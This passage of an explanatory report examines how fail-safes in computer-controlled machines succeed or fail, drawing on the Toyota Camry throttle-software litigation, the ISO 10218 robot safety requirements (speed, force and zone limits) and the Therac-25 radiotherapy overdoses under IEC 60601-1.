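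NASA also found no electrical fault in the throttle system that could disable the brakes. But a wide-open throttle can weaken them mechanically, because the Camry's power brakes use vacuum from the engine, which supplies very little of it when the throttle is wide open. A driver who pumps the brake pedal soon uses up the reserve. In the regulator's measurements on several vehicles, cited by Koopman, holding a car still against a wide-open throttle took between 15 and 44 pounds of force on the pedal with vacuum, and an average of 175 pounds (about 80 kilograms) without it. Carmakers therefore can't assume that a driver will always be able to overpower the engine by braking.

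### The case against the design

In October 2013, an Oklahoma jury heard *Bookout v. Toyota*, a lawsuit over a fatal 2007 crash of a 2005 Camry, a model year that neither recall covered. Toyota's lawyer argued that the driver, Bookout, had pressed the accelerator by mistake and braked too late. The company's software expert testified that no realistic fault in the throttle system explained the crash, and that the fail-safes would catch any realistic failure. The plaintiffs pointed to 150 feet of skid marks as a sign that the driver was braking against an open throttle.

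The plaintiffs had two paid software experts. Barr, in *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides for his testimony, reports that he and his colleagues studied Toyota's source code for about 18 months. Koopman, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, testified on safety design and hadn't seen the source code. Both were arguing for the plaintiffs as well as analyzing the engineering, and neither gives Toyota's side in as much detail as his own. But Barr had evidence about the monitor chip that NASA's earlier investigation lacked, because his team reviewed the chip's software, which a supplier, Denso, had written. NASA's published analysis covers only the main processor's software, and a Toyota engineer testified that Toyota didn't receive the monitor's source code or review its design.

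The main processor ran 24 programs, or *tasks*, which took turns on the chip. One of them, called Task X in the court papers, calculated the throttle command from the pedal position. According to Barr, all five fail-safe modes also ran in Task X. If Task X stopped, another task would keep driving the motor, so the throttle could stay open at its last setting. The software that should have limited the throttle or cut the fuel would have stopped too.

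Koopman explains the objection with the idea of a *fault containment region*, a part of a system with a boundary that faults cannot cross in either direction. One fault may do any amount of damage inside the boundary, so engineers must assume that it can disable any fail-safe there, including the one meant to catch it. Five fail-safes in one task protect against a broken sensor or a jammed valve, which are outside the region, but not against the failure of the task itself.

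A single wrong bit in the operating system's memory could stop a task. NASA had said this memory had hardware to correct such errors, but Barr and Koopman say the 2005 model had none. Barr also reports software bugs that could corrupt memory. He says the area for temporary data could be 94% full, whereas Toyota had told the earlier investigators 41%. If that area overflows, it can overwrite the list that keeps tasks running.

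The watchdog should have detected a stopped task. In a well-designed system, the software sends the watchdog its regular signal only after confirming that every task is running. In the Camry, a routine driven by a hardware timer sent the signal, and that routine kept running when most of the ordinary tasks had stopped. Koopman reports that the watchdog could detect the stopping of only one task, which ran every millisecond.

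The monitor chip was the last defence, but according to Barr, its main checks covered the path from the throttle command to the valve and not the path from the pedal to the command. A throttle that followed a wrong command therefore passed those checks. The car had two pedal sensors, but Koopman points out that both signals entered the computer through one input block on the monitor chip, which passed them on to the main processor. A fault in that block could corrupt both signals. Koopman proposes instead that each processor read one pedal sensor and one throttle sensor through its own input circuit, and that the two processors compare results.

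### Stopping a task on purpose

The plaintiffs' team tested these claims on cars by stopping software tasks. In one test, with cruise control set to 68 mph (109 km/h), the throttle stuck open after a task stopped. The car accelerated past 90 mph, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

In another test, at about 45 mph, the driver's foot was resting lightly on the brake when the task stopped. The accelerator no longer had any effect, and again more than 30 seconds passed without any fail-safe acting. The fail-safe worked when the driver took the foot completely off the brake, which few people would do in a runaway car.

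This odd behaviour comes from the "brake echo check". The main processor reports to the monitor chip whether the driver is braking, and the chip compares the report with the actual brake signal. Once Task X has stopped, the report no longer changes. If the driver then presses the brake, the report and the signal differ, and the chip cuts the throttle. But if the driver was already braking when Task X stopped, the two match until the driver releases the brake, so the chip doesn't cut the throttle before then. Toyota's expert called the check a designed fail-safe against unintended acceleration. Barr replied that no one would design such a fail-safe to wait for the driver to act.

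Barr's results for the death of each of the 24 tasks come from his own side's tests, tests by Toyota's expert and analysis of the code. For 15 tasks, the death went undetected in at least one vehicle test. For one, the watchdog reset the computer. For four, including Task X, a protective reaction came only if the driver moved a pedal, and for the other four the engine stalled for various reasons. Many of the tasks that died undetected did jobs such as firing a single cylinder's spark, and losing them would make the engine run badly rather than race.

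These tests are good evidence of what happened once a task had stopped, but they don't show how often tasks stop on the road. Koopman roughly estimates how often hardware faults occur. About 430,000 Camrys built in a year, each driven an hour a day, would accumulate about 157 million hours annually. At 0.2 dangerous faults per million hours for each chip, that makes about 31 faults a year. Such faults are therefore hard to dismiss as unrealistic, but not all of them would cause a runaway car, since the fail-safes catch some and many of the rest would have other effects.

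### What the jury decided

The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in compensation, half to Bookout and half to the estate of Schwarz, the passenger. Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. Because this was a civil case, the jury only had to find that a defect in the throttle system had probably caused the crash. It didn't have to identify the exact fault. Barr acknowledged that he couldn't name the specific software defect with certainty. He said the car kept no record of such errors and restarting it removed the evidence.

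The verdict therefore didn't establish that a particular bug opened the throttle that day, or that electronics caused the other complaints. It also didn't settle the engineering dispute, and as of 2014 Toyota still denied that its design was defective. At that time, Koopman knew of no other trial over the throttle software. Toyota's $1.2 billion criminal penalty in 2014 concerned the floor mats and sticking pedals, not the electronics.

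The jury also did not find that Toyota had broken a software safety standard. The ISO 26262 standard appeared in 2011, years after the company built the car. Earlier guidelines from MISRA, a car-industry software group, graded software by integrity level, but Koopman notes that carmakers were free to ignore them. The experts could only compare the Camry with what they considered good practice.

Even so, the monitor's weakness is fairly well established, because NASA and the plaintiffs' experts agree that the monitor chip didn't check the throttle command against the pedal. How much that contributed to real crashes is still unknown.

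### What the second processor can measure

A second processor protects only against faults that it can observe with its own inputs. The Camry's monitor chip could detect a dead main processor because the regular signal stopped, and a frozen brake report because it had the brake signal for comparison. But it had no independent measure of how much acceleration the driver had requested, and more computing power would not have given it one.

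Barr proposed that the monitor chip reset the main computer if the driver is braking and the throttle isn't closing. The chip already had the inputs it needed. He says the change would have added nothing to the cost of each car, and that a reset at speed causes only a brief dip in engine revolutions.

The brake signal is valuable because it can conflict with the accelerator signal. When a floor mat holds the accelerator down, both pedal sensors work correctly, and an E-Gas level 2 monitor would calculate that full power is permitted. It would reach the same result if two sensor faults imitated a pressed pedal. In both cases, the driver's foot on the brake may be the only sign of trouble that a computer can measure.

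In 2012 the US regulator, NHTSA, proposed requiring a brake-throttle override, which reduces engine power when the driver presses both pedals. Its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* (2019) withdrew the proposal because, by model year 2018, manufacturers were voluntarily fitting overrides to all light vehicles sold in the country. The agency also dropped its plan for new tests of electronic throttles. The existing rule requires the throttle to return to idle when the driver releases the pedal or part of the control system is disconnected, but the agency doubted that disconnection was the main danger in an electronic system. It also judged that functional-safety guidelines, which focus on the design process, would be hard to turn into performance tests.

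The proposed override test covered the case where the accelerator pedal stays down while the driver brakes. An override inside the main software could pass that test and still stop working if that software failed. Koopman reports that the 2010 Camry's brake override ran inside the main software, in Task X.

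## How do robot standards limit speed, force and access to zones?

An industrial robot is easier to guard than a car because standing still is nearly always safe for it (unlike a walking humanoid, which falls when it loses power), and sensors in its joints measure the arm's position and speed. ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, can therefore list the protective functions individually and grade them, which ISO 26262 leaves to the manufacturer.

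The standard has two parts, and ISO replaced the 2011 editions of both in February 2025. Part 1 is for manufacturers, who sell an arm with its controller but without a tool. Part 2 is for integrators, who attach a gripper or a welding gun and install the arm in a workplace. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, points out that a factory that buys an arm and builds its own cell is also an integrator, even if it doesn't consider itself one. Nelson Shea has chaired the ISO group responsible for the standard and works for a robot maker.

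The standard is voluntary in Europe. The EU listed both parts in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of the ISO robotics committee, so authorities now presume that a machine built to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. National standards bodies must withdraw conflicting standards by March 2027, according to the European edition of Part 2, ISO's *Robotics* (2025).

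### What the standard requires

ISO 10218 grades protective functions by the performance levels (PL) of ISO 13849. PL d, like SIL 2, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. PL c allows up to three and PL b up to ten.

The 2011 edition required PL d for a robot's protective functions almost across the board. Part 1 named only a few such functions, whereas the new edition requires more than 20, by Nelson Shea's count. Part 2 now has a long table that marks each function as mandatory, conditional (mandatory in certain circumstances) or optional, and gives most of them a default level. IBF Solutions reproduces four entries:

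| Function | Status | Intended result | Default level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Mandatory | All hazardous machine functions cease | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | Mandatory | The hazardous functions that protective devices control cease | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | Mandatory | Speed stays at or below a set value of at most 250 mm/s | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Enabling function | Conditional | Protective stop | PL d or SIL 2 |

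The emergency stop has the lowest grade because designers treat it as a backup. It works only if someone notices the danger and presses the button. The protective stop acts automatically when a gate opens or somebody breaks a light beam, and people rely on it when they walk into the cell.

Reduced speed protects a technician who works inside the fence while the arm is live. In KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview about the draft standard, two specialists at an automation company welcomed the clarification that a protective function must monitor the speed of all but the weakest robots in manual reduced-speed mode. The technician usually also holds a three-position enabling switch, which allows the arm to move only while it is in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the arm, because a frightened person may do either.

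*Changes to ISO 10218* (Taczała, 2025) gives monitored standstill as an example of a conditional function. A cell needs it when, for instance, an operator hands parts to a robot that has stopped but still has power. An example of an optional function is slowing the arm in areas where it may come close to somebody.

A designer can depart from a default level after a more comprehensive risk assessment, which also means more paperwork. This is a compromise between using a fixed level and basing each level on an assessment of the actual risk, as KAN's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots* called for. KAN represents German occupational-safety interests in standards work. The contents list in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) marks the annex containing the table as normative, so the table is binding on anyone who claims conformity, although IBF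 Solutions describes the annex as informative.

### Weak robots and all the others

Part 1 now divides robots into two classes. A Class I robot must meet three conditions:

- Its moving parts weigh 10 kilograms or less.
- Its tool cannot move faster than 250 millimetres per second.
- It cannot press with more than 50 newtons, about the weight of five litres of water.

These figures describe what the arm can do at full power with every protective function switched off. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), of Italy's workplace-accident insurer INAIL, explain in *New standards for industrial robots* that a strong arm is still Class II even if software limits it to 250 mm/s. They analysed the final draft. Mounting a light arm on a moving base usually puts it in Class II too, because the base counts towards the weight.

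The 50-newton limit comes from research on pain. Spread over half a square centimetre, 50 newtons gives a pressure of 100 newtons per square centimetre, which is below the pain limits for every part of the body studied. Ferraro and colleagues noticed that the draft was inconsistent, since another table in it required measurement over at least one square centimetre, which would halve the calculated pressure.

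Protective functions in Class I robots need only PL b or SIL 1, and a single circuit without self-checks can achieve PL b. IBF Solutions expects the vast majority of robots to fall into Class II. Taczała, who manages industrial robots at Mitsubishi Electric, sees uses for Class I robots in laboratories, electronics assembly and sorting light products, but few in car making or metalworking.

The lower grade can cause problems for integrators. Suppose an integrator fits a Class I arm with a tool that is dangerous in itself, and the risk assessment requires PL d for the stop. If the stop signal has to pass through both the tool's circuit and the arm's PL b circuit, the whole chain can't be better than PL b. Ferraro and colleagues suggest that the integrator either add a separate protective function outside the robot's controller or choose an arm with more built-in self-checking than Class I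 requires. They would like the standard to include more guidance on which Class I robots suit high-risk work.

### Two channels

For Class II, the traditional requirement is PL d with a *Category 3* structure. ISO 13849 also defines the categories, which describe how a protective circuit behaves when part of it fails. In Category 3, no single fault may disable the safety function and, where reasonably practicable, the circuit must detect the fault by the next time it has to act.

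Designers normally achieve this with two channels. For example, the switch on a gate in a robot's fence has two contacts, each wired to its own processor in a safety controller. Each processor holds one of two contactors closed, and the motor current flows through both contactors in series. When someone opens the gate, both processors open their contactors. If one contactor has welded shut, the other still interrupts the current. A small auxiliary contact on each contactor shows whether it opened, and if one didn't, the controller prevents the robot from restarting. In many newer robots, two signals to the motor drives replace these contactors, and losing either signal blocks the electronic switching that produces torque.

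A second fault can defeat a Category 3 circuit if the first goes undetected. The category does not require a separate computer for protection, and both channels may be in the robot's own cabinet.

As an alternative, the standard also accepts SIL 2 with a *hardware fault tolerance* of 1, which means the function survives any one hardware fault, over a working life of at least 20 years. The 2011 edition already allowed this, and the 2025 edition adds a second alternative, SIL 2 or PL d with fewer than 4.43 dangerous failures per ten million hours. That limit equals about one failure in 257 years of continuous running, less than half the rate that SIL 2 normally permits.

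The new option does not require a particular structure, so Ferraro and colleagues conclude that a manufacturer could now use Category 2, in which one channel does the work and a separate circuit tests it at intervals. If the channel fails between tests, the protection is lost until the next test. KEBA's specialists wondered whether single-channel robots would follow. The option replaces a guarantee about any single fault with a calculated failure rate that covers only random hardware failures. This looks like a real loosening, though the stricter numerical limit partly compensates.

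Category 3 remains common practice. Universal Robots, a large maker of robots that work beside people, lists PL d with Category 3 for every protective function in *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces*, part of its manual.

### Keeping the arm inside a space

A robot arm can usually reach much further than its job requires. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* covers four ways to restrict its reach. The simplest is a mechanical steel stop that blocks a joint. Another is an electro-mechanical limit, in which a joint that turns too far trips a switch that cuts power to the motors.

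Software-based limits are more flexible. Sensors measure the angle of each joint, and the safety controller uses these angles to calculate the arm's position. It triggers a stop if any part of the arm crosses a virtual wall. A dynamic limit moves the wall during the cycle, for example to keep the robot in the left half of the cell while an operator loads the right half.

A robot arm can travel past a virtual wall before it stops, because the wall isn't a physical barrier. Suppose the tool crosses the wall at 2 metres per second, the controller takes 50 milliseconds to react, and the brakes slow the arm by 5 metres per second every second. The tool travels 10 centimetres before braking starts and another 40 while it brakes, so the wall has to be at least half a metre inside the real fence.

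A robot arm takes longer to stop when it is carrying a heavy load or stretched out, so a stopping time or distance measured once with an empty gripper can be badly wrong. Part 1 includes functions that limit stopping time and stopping distance, and a binding method for measuring both. A controller with a stopping-distance limit continually estimates how far the arm would travel before stopping, and keeps the speed low enough to stop within the set distance. These limits don't depend on what planned the motion, so they are also of interest for robots run by learned models.

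### Keeping people out of a zone

Part 2 requires safeguards around the danger, but the cell doesn't need a fence. Nelson Shea notes that the safeguards can be scanners, light curtains or the robot's own protective functions.

A light curtain is a row of infrared beams between two posts. A laser scanner sweeps a beam across the floor and times the reflections to measure distance. Each device has two outputs that stay on while the zone is clear. When somebody interrupts a beam or enters the scanned area, both outputs switch off, and the robot's safety controller carries out a protective stop. A broken cable also triggers the stop.

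Stops differ in when, or whether, the controller cuts power to the motors. It can cut power at once and let the brakes stop the arm, slow the arm under control and then cut power, or keep the motors powered and monitor that nothing moves. Universal Robots calls the last kind a "safeguard stop", and the robot can resume from it without restarting its motors.

A light curtain detects someone crossing it but not someone already standing behind it. If the robot restarted as soon as the beams were clear, it could hit that person. The usual safeguard is a restart interlock, which keeps the robot stopped until someone presses a reset button located outside the zone, with a view of the whole interior. Scanners can also cover the floor of the zone, though a pallet or a machine may hide part of it.

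Conveyors create another gap because the controller has to suspend, or *mute*, the light curtain for a few seconds to let a pallet through. A person could slip through beside the pallet, so the openings and the sensors that trigger muting need careful design.

### Speed and separation monitoring

In many workplaces, people approach a robot dozens of times an hour, and a full stop each time would make it impractical. *Speed and separation monitoring* lets the robot keep working while somebody is nearby, as long as it could still stop before touching them. Scanners or other sensors measure the person's position, and joint sensors measure the robot's position and speed. The safety controller compares the actual distance between them with the distance required at that moment, and slows or stops the arm when the gap is too small.

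The method comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for people and robots working together, most of which is now in Part 2. The required distance is

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

S_h is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops. Unless the system measures the person's speed, designers assume the person walks straight towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. S_r is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, and S_s is how far it travels while braking. C allows for undetected body parts that may be closer to the robot, such as an arm stretched out above a scanner that only detects legs. The last two terms are the errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

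The following numbers are illustrative. The system takes 100 milliseconds to react, and the robot takes 300 milliseconds to stop from 1 metre per second, or 75 milliseconds from 0.25 metres per second. The scanner is 30 centimetres above the floor. For that height, ISO 13855, a standard on the placement of protective devices, gives a reach of 1,080 millimetres.

| Term | At 1 m/s | At 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
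| Person's approach, S_h | 640 mm | 280 mm |
| Robot's travel while reacting, S_r | 100 mm | 25 mm |
| Robot's stopping distance, S_s | 150 mm | 9 mm |
| Reach past the sensor, C | 1,080 mm | 1,080 mm |
| Error in the person's position, Z_d | 100 mm | 100 mm |
| Error in the robot's position, Z_r | 30 mm | 30 mm |
| Required distance, S | 2,100 mm | 1,524 mm |

Slowing the robot to a quarter of its speed shortens the separation distance by only about 58 centimetres, because more than half of the total distance comes from reach and measurement error. Using a better sensor can therefore help more than slowing the robot. At a robot speed of 1 metre per second, every additional 100 milliseconds of reaction time adds 26 centimetres, because the person and the robot approach each other at 2.6 metres per second.

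A normative annex of Part 2 contains the separation-distance rule, but the accuracy of the result depends on the values the integrator enters. Someone who runs towards the robot covers more distance than the formula allows for.

### Power and force limiting

The other main method is to let the robot sometimes touch people but keep the contact mild. Most robots that work without fences use this method. The safety controller uses torque sensors in the joints, or measurements of motor current, to determine how hard the arm is pushing against something, and it stops the arm if the force passes a set limit.

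Part 2 distinguishes two kinds of contact. In *transient* contact, the robot bumps into a body part that is free to move away. In *quasi-static* contact, it clamps the body part against something, such as a hand against a table, and the pressure lasts. ISO/TS 15066 sets a quasi-static limit for each body region and doubles it for transient contact, except on the skull and face. Designers should prevent contact with the head wherever they reasonably can.

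Force monitoring works well against clamping, where force builds up over time, but it is often too slow for a bump. The specification models the body part as a mass behind a spring. In that model, the force on a struck hand peaks about 4 milliseconds after first touch, long before most controllers could detect the contact and brake. Protecting the hand therefore depends on limiting the arm's speed before the collision.

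The permitted speed follows from the conservation of energy. Two bodies that collide at a relative speed v have an energy of ½μv² to get rid of, where μ is their combined effective mass. If all of it goes into compressing a spring of stiffness k, the peak force F satisfies ½μv² = F²/2k. Solving for the speed gives

v = F/√(μk), with 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R.

Here m_H is the effective mass of the body part and m_R is the effective mass of the robot. The specification sets m_R to the mass of the load, including the tool, plus half the mass of the arm's moving parts.

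Take an arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a load of 5 kilograms, so that m_R is 15 kilograms. A hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre. The combined mass μ is then about 0.58 kilograms, and √(μk) comes to 208. The transient limit for the hand is 280 newtons, so the arm may move at 280/208, or about 1.35 metres per second. With the values from ISO/TS 15066 for other regions, the same arm gets quite different limits:

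| Body region | Effective mass | Stiffness | Transient force limit | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers | 0.6 kg | 75 N/mm | 280 N | 1.35 m/s |
| Upper arm and elbow | 3 kg | 30 N/mm | 300 N | 1.10 m/s |
| Thigh and knee | 75 kg | 50 N/mm | 440 N | 0.56 m/s |
| Chest | 40 kg | 25 N/mm | 280 N | 0.54 m/s |

The allowed robot speed is highest for contact with the hand, because the hand is light and gets knocked aside. The chest has the same force limit and is modelled as a softer spring, but its allowed speed is lower because the mass of the torso is behind it. An integrator therefore has to work out which parts of the body the robot arm could hit, and in practice the lowest of the resulting speeds applies.

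The specification also limits pressure, which matters most when the contact area is small. Its lowest limit for the hand is 190 newtons per square centimetre, or 380 in transient contact. If an edge of the tool touches only a fifth of a square centimetre in transient contact, the permitted force falls to 76 newtons and the permitted speed to about 0.37 metres per second. Rounding or padding the edge would let the robot move faster.

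### How researchers measured pain

The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study that finished in 2014. Researchers pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults, slowly increasing the force until the person reported that it was starting to hurt. According to Ferraro and colleagues, the probe had a flat metal face of 1.4 square centimetres with edges rounded to a 2-millimetre radius.

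ISO/TS 15066 used the 75th percentile of the recorded values at each point as the limit. Around three-quarters of the measurements were lower, so most participants would already have felt some pain at the limit. Contact within the limits can therefore hurt, but pain usually starts well before injury, and the aim was to stay near the onset of pain. The doubling for transient contact is less directly supported by this experiment, which applied pressure slowly and did not test impacts.

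Part 2 sets requirements for power and force limiting, and for checking a finished application against biomechanical limits. But ISO marks the annex with the body-region values as informative, so the values are formally guidance. Most integrators will probably treat them as mandatory anyway, because anyone who used higher values would have to justify them after an accident.

### What the limits leave out

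A robot holding a knife can stay within its speed limit and still cut somebody badly. The Mainz probe was blunt, so the pain limits can't be used to judge the danger of a blade, a hot nozzle or a needle. Universal Robots warns that its safety system does not protect or monitor the tool. This is one reason the 2025 edition avoids the term "collaborative robot". According to ISO, people can verify only a *collaborative application*, which includes the arm, the tool and the workpiece.

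Wrong settings are harder to notice. Suppose the integrator enters a load of zero, although the gripper and part together weigh 5 kilograms. For the arm in the example above, the formula then gives a speed limit of 0.63 metres per second for contact with the chest, instead of 0.54. At the higher speed, the actual impact force would be about 327 newtons, which exceeds the limit of 280.

Force monitoring also becomes less accurate. A controller typically calculates how hard the arm is pushing by subtracting the weight the arm is set to carry. If that setting leaves out the 5 kilograms, the controller registers their weight as a downward pull of 49 newtons. When the arm then presses down on a hand, this false pull offsets part of the hand's upward push, so a stop that the integrator set at 140 newtons triggers at about 189.

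The position of the tool tip is another such setting. Suppose the wrist turns at one radian per second and the integrator has entered the tip's distance from the axis as 100 millimetres. The controller then calculates a tip speed of 100 millimetres per second. If the tip is actually 400 millimetres from the axis, it moves at 400 millimetres per second, well over the limit of 250 that the technician inside the fence relies on. Both channels of a Category 3 circuit would miscalculate the speed, because they use the same wrong distance.

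Both parts of the standard therefore have clauses on load and tool-tip settings, and Part 2 also has clauses on checking the parameters of protective functions after installation. The new edition also requires a cybersecurity risk assessment. Taczała lists authenticated protection of the safety configuration as one possible measure, so that an intruder can't raise a limit unnoticed.

All this gives a lot of responsibility to the integrator, who may be a small firm or the factory's own maintenance department, working from a document of more than 200 pages. ISO is preparing a guide to it, *Robotics — Safety design for industrial robot systems — Part 3*. IBF Solutions expected publication at the end of 2025, but it was still a draft in mid-2026.

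ISO 10218 covers only working adults in workplaces closed to the public. Both parts of the standard exclude consumer products, service robots that the public can approach, and medical robots. The pain limits fit this scope because the Mainz researchers tested only healthy adults. ISO 13482 covers service robots, and the rules for medical electrical equipment cover surgical robots.

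## What do medical-device standards require when software controls the treatment?

Factory robots are nearly always safe when they stand still, but many medical devices treat patients with something that is harmful in larger amounts, such as radiation or insulin. Their protective functions must therefore allow the right dose and block a wrong one. The best-known failure involved the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that massively overdosed six patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987.

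No official body investigated the Therac-25 accidents as a series. Leveson and Turner reconstructed them from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, manufactured the machines and installed eleven of them.

### One beam and three turntable positions

The Therac-25 could treat shallow tumours with electrons or deeper ones with X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam:

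| Position | Equipment in the beam | Beam |
|---|---|---|
| Electron | Magnets that spread the beam, and a dose sensor | 5 to 25 million electronvolts, low current |
| X-ray | A target that turns electrons into X-rays, a filter that evens them out, and a dose sensor | 25 million electronvolts, about 100 times the current |
| Field light | A mirror and a lamp for aiming, with no dose sensor | None |

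X-ray treatment needs the much higher current because the filter absorbs most of the radiation. The main danger of such a machine is that the high-current beam could come on when the target and filter are not in place.

On the Therac-25, three small switches sensed the turntable's position and sent it to the computer, which also moved the turntable and controlled whether the beam could come on. AECL and a French company, CGR, had developed an earlier model, the Therac-20, from a machine that hospitals had used without a computer. The Therac-20 kept that machine's mechanical interlocks and had separate circuits that monitored the spreading of the electron beam. For the Therac-25, AECL chose not to duplicate all of this hardware and relied more on software. One programmer wrote that software over several years, starting from an older model's code. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming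 errors.

### An edit that was too fast

On 21 March 1986, a man came to a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, for 180 rads (1.8 gray) of electron treatment. The operator mistakenly typed "x" for X-ray, moved the cursor back up, changed it to "e" for electron, and pressed the return key until she reached the bottom of the screen. The console showed that the beam was ready, and she turned it on.

Several parts of the program shared a variable that stored the chosen mode. One part used it to position the turntable. Another used it to look up the beam settings and then adjusted several magnets, which took about eight seconds. The program was supposed to check for edits throughout that time, but a bug made it stop checking after the first magnet. The operator finished her correction within the eight seconds. The turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings, and nothing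 checked that the two matched.

The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". Because it had only paused, the operator pressed a key to proceed, and the beam hit the patient again as he was trying to get up. Later simulations suggested that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, on a spot about a centimetre across. He died five months later. Three weeks after the first accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died in May.

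AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction after the first accident. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to find out how to reproduce it, and he had to practise the edit before he was fast enough to trigger the fault at will. Ordinary testing was unlikely to find the fault, because a tester who typed slowly would never see it.

The software checked for excessive radiation, but it shut off the high voltage only after three high readings in a row, which took about 300 milliseconds. Waiting for repeated readings filters out electrical noise, but it was too slow for a fault that could deliver a fatal dose in a fraction of a second.

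### A counter that returned to zero

The last accident, on 17 January 1987 in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. An operator put the turntable in the field-light position to check a patient's alignment, then gave the "set" command to return it to the treatment position.

While the machine was being readied, one routine ran several hundred times. Each pass added 1 to a variable, and the program checked the turntable only if the variable was not zero. The variable was a single byte, which can hold numbers only up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the command just as this happened, and the full beam came on with only the mirror in its path.

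The patient should have received 86 rads in total and may have received 8,000 to 10,000. He already had terminal cancer and died in April of complications related to the overdose. AECL corrected the fault by setting the variable to a fixed non-zero value instead of adding to it.

Nobody established the causes of the other three accidents. After the Hamilton, Ontario, accident in July 1985, AECL suspected a faulty position switch but couldn't reproduce the failure. It changed the design to tolerate the failure of any one switch and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". The clinic in Yakima had this modification when its machine first overdosed a patient that December. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later thought that the counter fault had probably caused the Hamilton accident. If so, AECL had made the switches more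 reliable, but the program still sometimes failed to check them.

### Why the dose sensors read low

The dose sensors were *ion chambers*, in which radiation knocks electrons off gas molecules and electrodes collect the resulting charge. Within the chamber's working range, more radiation produces more charge. The concentrated beam at Tyler produced more charge than the chambers could measure, so they saturated and indicated a low dose. The console displayed 6 units when the operator had requested 202.

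Hager had the same problem when he measured the beam. He first read about 804 rads, then realised that his own chamber had saturated. After adjusting the equipment, he measured a dose above 4,000 rads, and AECL then measured 25,000. At Yakima, the beam came on in the one position that had no chamber, and the console showed no dose.

A low reading made it seem sensible to continue. An operator could resume after a pause by pressing a single key, up to five times in a row, and pauses were common. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, which staff attributed to underdoses. The manual didn't explain the malfunction codes. According to *Medical Devices*, an appendix to Leveson's book *Safeware*, AECL had expected to use them only during its own development.

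### The same fault on the Therac-20

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, looked for the fault on the Therac-20 that the centre used for teaching. The machine's fuses and breakers blew as often as three times a week when a new class of students arrived, then not at all for months. Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing prescriptions triggered the same bug as at Tyler. The Therac-20's separate protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the bug blew fuses but hurt no patients.

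This is about as close to a controlled comparison as accident history offers, because both machines had the same software mistake but only one had the independent circuits. The comparison covers only the editing fault, since Leveson and Turner don't report that anyone found the counter fault on the Therac-20.

The interlocks also hid the mistake, because nobody had much reason to ask why the fuses kept blowing as long as the interlocks worked. AECL reused some of the Therac-20's routines in a machine without the same protection. A maker that records and investigates each interlock trip can find such faults before it reuses the code.

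### The hardware that AECL put back

AECL didn't install an independent turntable sensor before the deaths at Tyler, although a consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended one in September 1985 and Canada's radiation protection bureau had requested one that November. The sensor might not have saved the Tyler patients, because the turntable was in the right position for the corrected prescription but the beam settings were wrong. A circuit that stopped the beam after one excessive pulse would have been more useful there.

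AECL's first correction plan, in June 1986, included a single-pulse circuit that could shut down the beam independently of the software. But AECL still hadn't installed the planned changes when the second Yakima accident happened, and its quality manager said they would have prevented the accident.

The FDA then found the plan insufficient. In a letter of 10 February 1987, which Leveson and Turner reproduce, it declared the machine defective and required "hardware interlocking of the turntable" before the beam could start. Eight days later, an FDA director wrote in an internal memo that the agency could not find every way the software might fail, and that other faults might still cause serious injury. At the request of the US and Canadian regulators, AECL advised hospitals to stop routine treatment until the changes were ready. The plan the FDA approved that year included both the turntable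 interlock and the single-pulse circuit.

An outside consultant also inspected the most critical code and found no way that the functions for spreading the beam and selecting its energy would go wrong, but the code was too complex to give much confidence in that result. AECL therefore agreed to add interlocks independent of the computer for both functions. Leveson and Turner advised other manufacturers "not to remove standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control".

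### Safety with one fault present

The general standard for electrical medical equipment, IEC 60601-1, doesn't make that advice a requirement. It requires a device to remain safe in a *single-fault condition*, when one protective measure has failed or one abnormal condition is present.

A manufacturer can meet this requirement in two main ways. One is to use a single protective measure whose chance of failure is negligible, such as reinforced insulation. The other is to use two measures, provided that the device or its users will detect the failure of the first before the second fails, or that the second is very unlikely to fail during the device's service life. The standard therefore doesn't always require a second channel, but it is hard to argue that complex software has a negligible chance of failure. A single software mistake allowed the Therac-25 to deliver a fatal dose, so its design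 would be very difficult to defend under this test.

In Compliance Magazine's *The IEC 60601 Family of Standards and the 4th Edition* explains that the requirement covers two kinds of safety. *Basic safety* means freedom from unacceptable risk due to physical hazards such as electric shock and fire. *Essential performance* is any clinical function whose loss or degradation would create an unacceptable risk of another kind. For a syringe pump, insulation falls under basic safety, and delivering the drug at roughly the set rate is probably essential performance. The manufacturer specifies how far that rate may drift, so safety depends heavily on how well the manufacturer understands the treatment.

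A technical report from IEC (2025) gives worked examples of how a device can maintain essential performance when one fault is present. The standard is still in its third edition, published in 2005 and amended in 2012 and 2020. Twelve working groups are writing a fourth edition, and In Compliance Magazine expects the first nearly complete draft to go out for voting in late 2028.

### How an outside limit lowers the software class

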